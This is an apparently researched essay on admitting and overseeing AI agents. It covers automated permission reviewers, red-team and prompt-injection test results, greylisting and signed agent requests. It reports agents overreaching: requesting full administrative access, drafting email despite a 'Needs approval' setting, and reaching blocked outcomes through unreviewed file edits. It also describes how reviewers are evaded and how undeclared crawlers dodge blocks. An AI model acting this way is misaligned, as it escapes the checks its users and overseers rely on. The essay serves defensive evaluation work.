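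If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, the count is almost no evidence of its own conduct. Perplexity's argument about users is reasonable, since a person who asks an agent to read one page may well deserve better treatment than a company copying the whole site. But that supports letting the agent in under its own name and doesn't justify disguising it. Cloudflare had an interest in the dispute too, because a month earlier it had begun blocking AI crawlers by default and letting websites charge them for access.

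Blocking agents by name gives their makers a reason to disguise them. An agent that posed as a person could presumably reach some of the sites that blocked Ginzburg's openly identified agents, and its users would think it the better product. Companies that are caught can face consequences. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking what it said was the company's undeclared crawler. But the threat of removal can't deter a small company whose new agent isn't on the list.

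Suppose 100 agents visit a website, and 90 of them identify themselves. One of the 90 is harmful, and so are five of the ten that hide. A site that blocks every agent that identifies itself turns away 89 harmless agents and stops only one of the six harmful ones. If some of the harmless agents then start hiding too, the five harmful agents already hiding become harder to pick out. Amazon wants outside shopping agents to operate openly, but doing so makes them easier for Amazon to block.

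A bot can ignore robots.txt without hiding its identity. Google-Agent, for example, generally ignores the file but openly gives its name. Compliance is difficult to measure because counting each bot's violations relies on the names bots give, so a company that sends its unwelcome requests without a name will appear to comply perfectly.

### Does strictness cause the workarounds?

Much of this evidence shows only that strict rules and workarounds occur together, not that the rules cause the workarounds. A quarter of Claude Code sessions began with the checks off. Prompts may have worn those users out, but the users may also never have wanted prompts, or may have trusted the agent because it had worked well for months. Experienced users ran more of their sessions without approvals than new users did, which is consistent with both fatigue and trust.

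Interviews give better evidence of the cause, because people explain why they did something. The employee who wrote down his password, for example, said he did it because the password changed every month. But people who break a rule have a reason to blame it, and Adams and Sasse were too confident when they wrote that their research clearly identified the cause. Employees in their study also knew little about how attackers guess passwords, so some might have chosen weak ones under any rule.

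The hospital records are stronger evidence because nurses gave a reason for each override, and many of the reasons, such as a wristband that a patient had chewed, were outside their control. The records show that people override a check when it fails on legitimate work. This is narrower than the usual claim, because it doesn't show that people would override a strict check that worked. Nurses gave slow or difficult scanning as the reason for only 47 of the nearly 38,000 overrides.

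The Google Maps team first used an allowlist that it had to keep loosening, then switched to a rule that it could leave unchanged. Protection improved and the team had less work to do. This is a single case, reported by people who were promoting the new method, but it suggests that the loosening came from the kind of rule rather than from carelessness, because the team and the application stayed the same.

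Cloudflare also reported that Perplexity's undeclared requests followed a refusal. To confirm this, someone could pick websites at random, have half of them refuse a particular agent by name, and see whether unidentified visits rose only at those sites.

Anthropic may already have the data for a similar test on people. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, but at first left it optional for enterprise customers. If people were turning off the checks because they were annoying, the share of sessions that start with no checks should have fallen on the individual and team plans and changed much less on the enterprise ones. Those customers differ in other ways, so the test would have to compare each group with its own earlier trend. If the share hardly changed in either group, most of the people who turn off the checks probably don't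 want any, and making the rules less annoying won't persuade them to turn the checks back on.

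## Can an automated reviewer replace the permission prompt?

Someone who is tired of prompts but doesn't want to switch off every check can let another model answer them. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, does this for some of the agent's actions. Each action goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code checks a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also checks any narrow rules the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter. Matching actions run immediately.
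2. If the action edits a file inside the project folder, it also runs without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that programmers can inspect such edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Everything else goes to an automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer starts with a quick check, in which a model told to block when in doubt gives a one-word answer. Most actions pass and run. If the quick check flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. This second check is meant to let through harmless actions that the first one flagged.

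The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the contents because attackers hide instructions in them. A separate filter scans the contents before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like prompt injection.

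Auto mode still contains a default-deny rule. Under its instructions, the reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic says the reviewer initially trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project linked to it. A company has to list its other repositories, storage and domains, or the reviewer will block routine work with them.

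So somebody still has to maintain an allowlist, but a user's request can also count as permission. If an employee names the small travel service when asking for a ferry booking, the reviewer has evidence that the employee wants to use it. If the agent found the service on its own and tried to send it the passenger's details, the reviewer could block the transfer under a default rule against sending data to services the user never specified.

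### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. Anthropic says that in this case and two others it describes, Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user.

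After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running in the background with nobody to ask, it stops. These limits are a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the complete review:

| Test | Quick check alone | Complete review |
|---|---|---|
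| Harmless actions refused (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 500 harmless actions to review, the quick check alone would wrongly stop about 42 and the complete review about two. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the complete review wrongly stops at least one action is about 87%. If every refusal stopped the work, someone who left an agent working overnight would therefore usually find it waiting for an answer in the morning.

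The agent can continue after a refusal, so a false refusal usually requires only a single retry. The user loses only the extra time, whereas in the earlier cost model, refusing an honest request lost the request's whole benefit. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions for mistakes alone to reach the limit of 20 refusals.

Other companies may see more false refusals than Anthropic's employees did, especially before they have told the reviewer which services they trust. But the burden seems light at Gusto, the payroll company. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a refusal, whether mistaken or correct.

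The slower check reduces false refusals by letting more through, so it also misses more overreach. A miss rate of 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cost model's severe example, a reviewer is better than refusing everything only if it misses at most about 19%. The March figures don't show whether auto mode meets that standard.

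In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without saying that the agent may overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Tests that Anthropic arranged

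Anthropic then arranged a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it with other attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

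On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that improvement came on attacks Anthropic had studied, but the gains on the unseen set show that the reviewer hadn't just learned specific examples. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7% isn't an estimate of the reviewer's miss rate in normal use.

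Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists some design problems that the pilot exposed. A reviewer can block a risky change when the agent writes it, which may stop harmless work, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it, which leaves fewer chances to catch it. More context helps the reviewer understand an action but costs more and gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Apollo sells an agent-monitoring product and wants to run more campaigns like this one, so it has a stake in the idea that testing can improve reviewers.

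Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

That result is impressive for Claude but weak evidence for auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attempt by themselves and left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. With the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the three models in the auto mode test.

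The same test gives better evidence that automated review can work in OpenAI's product. Without the reviewer, 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and adding it prevented about 69% of those successes. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

The only comparison from ordinary use covers flagged work sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did this analysis itself, using accounts that had agreed to share their data.

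Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, and the figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes were equally dangerous. The systems might well flag auto mode sessions more often, since those tend to run longer. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions, or assign the modes at random.

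### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a university study, reported less favorable results. It tested auto mode on 128 requests that an agent could easily take too far. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer cluster, where similar jobs belong to other people. Others involved old code branches, stored files and services that needed restarting. The study used fixed rules to determine exactly what the user had authorized.

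The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% when the same model ran without permission checks to 32.8%.

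The unreviewed edits happened because the agent often couldn't find the command it expected, so it instead changed a file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. This part of the result may exaggerate the danger, because few companies control their cloud storage through a file in a programmer's project folder. But it does show a weakness in sending refusals back to the agent, which may be able to get the same effect through an edit that nobody reviews.

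The 70.3% is harder to dismiss, since it covers only actions the reviewer checked. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing it with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure came from accidents in everyday work, while their benchmark deliberately puts authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. They had also run the benchmark by April, before Anthropic reported its improvements from the Apollo pilot. Both figures could be right, because a programmer who mostly works alone on one project may rarely encounter authorized and unauthorized targets together, while an administrator who cleans up shared systems may do so every day.

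### When the command hides what it does

A reviewer can also interpret the request correctly and still fail to predict what a command will do. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a separate file in each project defines the command's steps, and in some projects those steps may also delete the source code and its history. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Shall We Approve?* to argue that a reviewer needs information about a command's effects as well as its text.

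One evaluation used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% in auto mode. Auto mode also blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the harmless versions.

Their alternative, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network off. It records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, then sends a short report to a reviewing model. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper cut the rate of harm on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins.

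On a broader set of 682 tasks, most of which didn't depend on hidden code in this way, the same replacement cut harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper's advantage is therefore largest on the tasks its makers built to show the problem. All these comparisons used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so they test auto mode's design rather than how well it works with Claude.

Caper adds little delay. Its reviewing model typically took 3.2 seconds, about as long as it took without the report, and the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command. But Caper can't rehearse everything. Booking a ferry, for example, needs the network, and the ferry operator's records can't be restored from a snapshot. A malicious program might also detect the rehearsal and do nothing harmful until later.

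Willison has described an attack that would be hard to stop with either design. A malicious software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. The command would look like a plausible setup step to Auto mode's reviewer. Caper would detect the helper's attempt to connect to the internet, but a legitimate helper would also need to connect to download files.

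### OpenAI reviews fewer actions

OpenAI's Auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, examines an action only when the agent needs to go beyond its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

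On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt-injection rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included deletions and tampering, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real incidents.

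OpenAI's design depends more on the sandbox and Anthropic's more on the reviewer. A sandbox enforces its limits however persuasive an attacker is, but it doesn't protect the files inside it. A "make clean" command that deletes the project's source code may run entirely inside the sandbox, so no reviewer would check it. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests wouldn't reach it.

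Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. They accept these limits partly because frustrated users were switching to full access, which has no sandbox protection.

### Do users know what the reviewer allows?

An automated reviewer that makes few mistakes can still leave people unsure what their agents may do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they tried out in May and June. The commercial agents tended to either prompt users often or make automated decisions that users could barely see or control.

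In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its permission for the email tool was set to "Needs approval". Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but the setting did not ensure that Claude asked for approval, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

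Their criticism applies less to the coding tools. Users can turn Claude Code's auto mode off, print its default rules and add their own, and OpenAI publishes the policy that Auto-review follows. But users can't know from reading a policy how a model will apply it to a particular command. An ordinary allowlist is crude, but anyone can look up whether a site is on it.

The 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed didn't solve the problem either. None fully combined low effort for users, precisely defined permissions, and enforcement by fixed rules or the user's own decision. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and most of the commercial agents handled this better.

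Wang and colleagues went further and argued that human participation is indispensable. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions and none adjusted its screening to the risk of each action. They took this as evidence that companies had learned not to rely on a model's judgment. That argument is much less convincing now, because auto mode was already available in April and by December Anthropic had made it the default for enterprise customers' interactive sessions too.

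Wang and colleagues' other arguments have held up better. A request often leaves out facts that decide whether an action is acceptable, such as whether a colleague still needs an old branch, and a model can't supply facts it wasn't given. This fits the cases in which auto mode's reviewer recognized a danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. They also warn that an attack that works on the agent may work on a reviewing model too. Anthropic partly avoids this by hiding web pages and files from the reviewer, but that also hides useful evidence.

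People often know the facts that an automated reviewer is missing, but they have to stop and think about them. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so sending every action back to a person would be a poor way to correct the reviewer's mistakes.

### Which actions should still go to a person?

A person's decision is most valuable when a mistake would be severe and hard to undo, or when the right answer depends on something only that person knows. Deleting a live database, paying money, publishing private information and sending a message in someone's name all qualify, but reading files and running tests rarely do.

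Companies that use auto mode reserve similar kinds of actions for human review. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who verifies each action himself when working on live infrastructure, and one at Nuro who checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

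For the ferry trip, an automated reviewer could handle the image domain, the search and the seat reservation. The employee would approve the payment, and perhaps the form with the passenger's details if the agent itself had chosen the travel service. The employee would then see one or two prompts instead of six.

Long coding sessions would need few prompts too. In Anthropic's study of agents built by its customers, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a session of 500 actions would produce four prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about 33 seconds to answer the best prompt, which showed the consequences of each action, so answering four would take a little over two minutes.

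Having few prompts won't be enough if people still answer them by reflex, as many of Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. Claude Code therefore requires more than a click to send code or secrets to an outside destination. Its reviewer is designed never to approve this, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For actions that are often legitimate, such as payments, Anthropic lets users and employers write "ask" rules, which still produce a prompt in auto mode.

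## How can newcomers be let in without letting attackers in?

A payment needs a person's attention because a mistake could be expensive. An employer can also reduce the harm from mistakes through graded admission, which means giving a newcomer limited powers and expanding them as it builds a good record. At first, the employer might let agents only run searches on the small travel service from the earlier example. After a month without trouble, the employer could let agents book there with a payment card capped at $200, and raise the cap later.

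The limits on a newcomer have to hold even if it is malicious. NVIDIA recommends enforcing them in the operating system, because the agent's own software can check the command it starts but not the other programs that command starts. It also suggests starting each isolated environment with few or no passwords and keys and adding only those the task needs, so that a harmful tool that gets in has little to steal.

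### What is probation worth?

In the severe case of the earlier cost model, where one stranger in 100 is harmful, full access is worth −4.01 on average and refusal is worth zero. Suppose probation keeps 0.6 of an honest stranger's benefit of 1 and reduces the possible loss from 500 to 50. It is then worth

0.99 × 0.6 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.09

Limited admission is therefore slightly better than either refusal or full access. If more than about 1.2% of strangers were harmful, refusal would be better.

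Tighter limits can do better if they cut the possible loss much more than they cut the benefit. The table adds a hypothetical read-only level that keeps 0.3 of the benefit and risks a loss of 2. The last column uses a harmful share of 12%, about what Koi first found on ClawHub.

| Choice | 1% harmful | 12% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Full access | −4.01 | −59.12 |
| Probation | +0.09 | −5.47 |
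| Read-only | +0.28 | +0.02 |

Probation also makes a careless reviewer less dangerous. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Asking reviewers with that catch rate about every request is worth −3.38 with full access, but +0.11 on probation.

Deciding when to end probation is harder. With these figures, full access becomes better than continued probation only when fewer than about one newcomer in 1,100 is harmful, so probation would first have to expose about 91% of the attackers. Good behavior when little is at stake is weak evidence of how someone will act when more is at stake, because many attackers can wait. The developer of the fake Postmark server published 15 harmless versions before the one that stole email.

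An employer could therefore raise the limits in small steps and check a tool again whenever it requests a new power. It could also keep most newcomers on limited powers permanently, since a ferry search doesn't need to read the company's email. Because an attacker with ten names can do ten times the damage one name's limit allows, the employer should also cap newcomers' combined spending.

### Greylisting, a mild probation for email

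Mail administrators have used a simple form of graded admission since 2003. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) defines greylisting broadly as giving an unknown sender degraded service until there is a reason to give better service. Typically, the receiving server records the sender's email address, the sending server's IP address and the recipient. If the combination is new, the receiving server returns a temporary error. An ordinary mail server tries again later, and once a waiting period has passed, the receiving server accepts the message and keeps the combination on record. Much spam software never tries again, because spammers care more about volume than about any one message.

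Greylisting requires no action from the sender, unlike the challenge-response systems that made strangers solve puzzles. It usually only delays honest senders' email.

In *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues tested greylisting in 2015 on four malware families that had sent over 70% of the world's spam the year before. They infected a computer with each of 11 samples and directed its mail to a server they controlled. Greylisting stopped every message from three of the families, which together sent over 43% of the world's spam.

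The fourth family, Kelihos, had adapted. It waited at least 300 seconds, the default waiting period in popular greylisting software, before trying again. When the researchers raised the wait to six hours, Kelihos kept trying and eventually got through.

Greylisting can delay mail for much longer than the wait a server sets. On a university department's server with a five-minute wait, only half of the delayed messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50. Pagani and colleagues couldn't tell from the records which messages were spam, so they also sent mail from ten large webmail services to a server with a six-hour wait. Two of the services gave up, one after about half an hour. Few administrators would choose a wait that long, but five of the ten services also sent the same message from several IP addresses, which can make each attempt look like a new sender. Greylisting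 software usually exempts the big webmail services for this reason, but a new company whose servers behave the same way gets no exemption.

In *Not that Simple*, Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022) found less harm to honest senders. Only four of 436 ordinary email providers failed to resend messages that greylisting had temporarily rejected. However, some of the volunteers who sent the test messages came from network operators' mailing lists, so their servers may have been unusually well run. Greylisting reduced spam by 36.9%. Refusing unencrypted mail reduced it by more than 65%, but would also have blocked mail from about 10% of the honest providers.

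Waiting can also give blocklists time to catch up with new spammers, but this exposed few of them on email consultant John Levine's server. Greylisting worked there mainly because most spammers didn't retry. In the week of records he examined for CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works*, about 67% of the 10,616 unfamiliar addresses never retried properly, whereas only 5.3% were on a blocklist by the time they came back.

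That is discouraging for anyone who wants to adapt greylisting for agents. Stealing a company's credentials is worth far more than delivering one spam message, so an attacker will gladly wait. The attacker who copied Paperclip's skills waited six days before making the copies malicious. But a delay can help where defenders inspect new software quickly. Defenders found the same attacker's two PyPI packages within two hours, so an employer that waited a day before installing anything new from PyPI would have avoided both. On skills.sh, where the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks, a day's wait would have done little.

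### Signing requests instead of seeking approval

Newcomers can build up a record only if gatekeepers can recognize them when they return. IP addresses are poor identifiers because people can change them. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) found that spammers could switch addresses quickly by relaying mail through home internet connections around the world. Friedman and Resnick wanted each person to have an identifier that they could never replace. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, offers agents and other automated visitors a weaker kind of identifier, a name that nobody else can easily use.

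Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The request includes the web address and the time the signature expires.
3. The website gets the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

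A valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request, not who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether a user authorized what it is doing. An agent's maker can also abandon one address and start again at another, just as a spammer can register a new domain. The draft includes nothing to prevent this, because its purpose is to help honest agents that want websites to recognize them.

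Thieves can misuse signatures too. The simplest kind covers the website's name but not the page or action, so anyone who copies one can reuse it on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. If someone steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its address, but a website will keep accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its saved copy of the public key.

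Web Bot Auth could still help a small company a lot. A signature stays the same when the agent moves to another rented server, and the company doesn't have to arrange anything with each website beforehand. A website can also set limits for each agent instead of each IP address. A ferry operator could let a new signed agent make 20 searches an hour, then allow more if it behaves well and its users buy tickets.

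The standard isn't finished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up a working group for it. At a meeting in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025), three participants pushed back on the proposals and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first. *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer, gives April 30, 2026 as the group's target for submitting its specifications. The group missed that date, since its own draft first appeared only in September. That draft expires in March 2027.

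Companies have started using signatures anyway. Cloudflare checks them for its customers, and its *The age of agents* names ChatGPT's agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first outside members of its "signed agents" category. Google still described its own signing as an experiment on November 17, 2026. So a small company can sign its agent's requests today, but the signature helps only at websites that check it and decide to let the agent in.

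### Who decides which signatures count?

Many websites let the company that runs their firewall decide which newcomers to admit, and critics worry that this company will become a new gatekeeper. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signing requests solves a real problem, but objects that the design makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". He thinks this is good for Cloudflare's business but bad for an open system. According to a TWiT podcast summary, Lou Maresca and Shoshana Weissman also accused Cloudflare of overreach. The summary warns of a future in which the company certifies every agent on the web.

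Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a toll booth for public information. Bright Data collects web data for customers, so it has a commercial interest. Its complaint is mostly about blocking and labeling agents, not about signatures. A website could check Web Bot Auth signatures without blocking anyone.

Cloudflare's main reply is that nobody has to rely on it. It has proposed registries, which are lists of the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone could write one, and website owners could choose whose lists to trust. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* adds that website owners can pick their own identity providers and that the company is "one option, not the whole stack".

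Cloudflare is right about the protocol, since any website can fetch the keys and check the signatures itself. But this doesn't fully answer the critics, who worry about who decides which agents get in. The standards for authenticating email are open too, and Carlos Fenollosa used them all, but the large providers still didn't deliver his mail. An agent will gain little from a registry that few websites use.

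Websites could reduce the danger of shutting out honest newcomers by accepting agents that appear in any one of several registries. Suppose three registries each independently list 60% of honest agents and 2% of harmful ones. Accepting agents from any of the three would admit about 94% of the honest agents and 6% of the harmful ones. This is the opposite of GitHub's rule that a server must pass every layer, and it suits low-risk access, such as searching, better than payments.

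Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a different system that would let a website tell wanted traffic from unwanted traffic, and limit how much an agent can send, without tying each request to a sender. That would make it harder to track an agent or single it out for refusal, but somebody would still have to decide which traffic is wanted.

### Keeping the lists up to date

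Most gatekeepers will probably keep an allowlist even if they adopt other measures, and they can make it less harmful by maintaining it better, for example by giving each entry an expiry date. Expiry dates reduce false admissions from entries that have become unsafe since they were approved. They also add work, because an employer with 200 entries that each last a year has to renew about four a week. Forgetting a renewal causes a false refusal.

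Mail administrators avoid much of this work by automatically renewing entries that are in use. The University of Würzburg extends a sender's entry in its greylisting system after each successful delivery, so the system delays only the first message from a regular correspondent. Kucherawy and Crocker warn that a server that rarely sends mail may drop off the list between messages and be delayed repeatedly. Automatic renewal would be riskier for agents, because if a stranger bought the small travel service's domain, agents' continued visits would renew its approval. An employer could let unused entries expire but recheck the others whenever a domain changes hands or a new version of a tool is released. The evidence for expiry comes from email, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tested it on agents' allowlists.

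Nobody counts false refusals, but an employer could estimate how common they are by logging refused requests and checking 50 at random by hand each month. If ten were legitimate, the true share of legitimate requests among refusals would probably be between 11% and 33%, which is imprecise but much better than no estimate. Checking only the most frequently refused sites would take less effort, but it would miss most newcomers because few people ask for them.

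The log takes some staff time and creates a privacy problem, since it shows what employees tried to do. GitHub and Schwab already record some refusals of agents, but somebody has to check those refusals to find out how many were mistakes.

An appeal lets a refused party ask for the decision to be reviewed. Appeals could help newcomers more than any other kind of upkeep, provided newcomers find out they were refused. An appeal needs a deadline, because a gatekeeper that never answers has in effect refused, and a rule for what happens if the deadline is missed. If the newcomer then gets full access, attackers will send more appeals than anyone can read, but the gatekeeper has little reason to hurry if the newcomer gets nothing.

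A sensible compromise is to give the newcomer read-only access until somebody answers the appeal. In the hypothetical table above, read-only access beats refusal as long as fewer than about 13% of the newcomers who appeal are harmful. Answering appeals takes staff time, and attackers may appeal more often than honest developers do. It isn't clear whether any gatekeeper for agents has tried appeals with a deadline.

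An employer can also let its teams make exceptions while keeping a central blocklist that nobody can override. NVIDIA recommends this for network access and calls it a "default-ask posture". The agent asks the user before connecting to an unfamiliar site, but it can't connect to a blocklisted site even if the user approves. NVIDIA would protect the agent's own configuration files more strictly. A person may edit them by hand, but the agent may not, even with approval, because an attacker who changed them could loosen the other rules.

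Local exceptions let more newcomers in and give employees less reason to work around the rules. On GitHub, employers can already let individual teams change the employer's allowlists and blocklists of MCP servers. An employer following NVIDIA's advice would let teams change only the allowlist.

NVIDIA's guidance includes no test results for default-ask. The central blocklist stops only known attackers, so a person has to judge everyone else and may approve prompts without reading them. Default-ask is therefore safer when newcomers also start with limited powers. An employee who hurriedly approves a fake travel site then risks the $200 on a capped card, but not the company's email.
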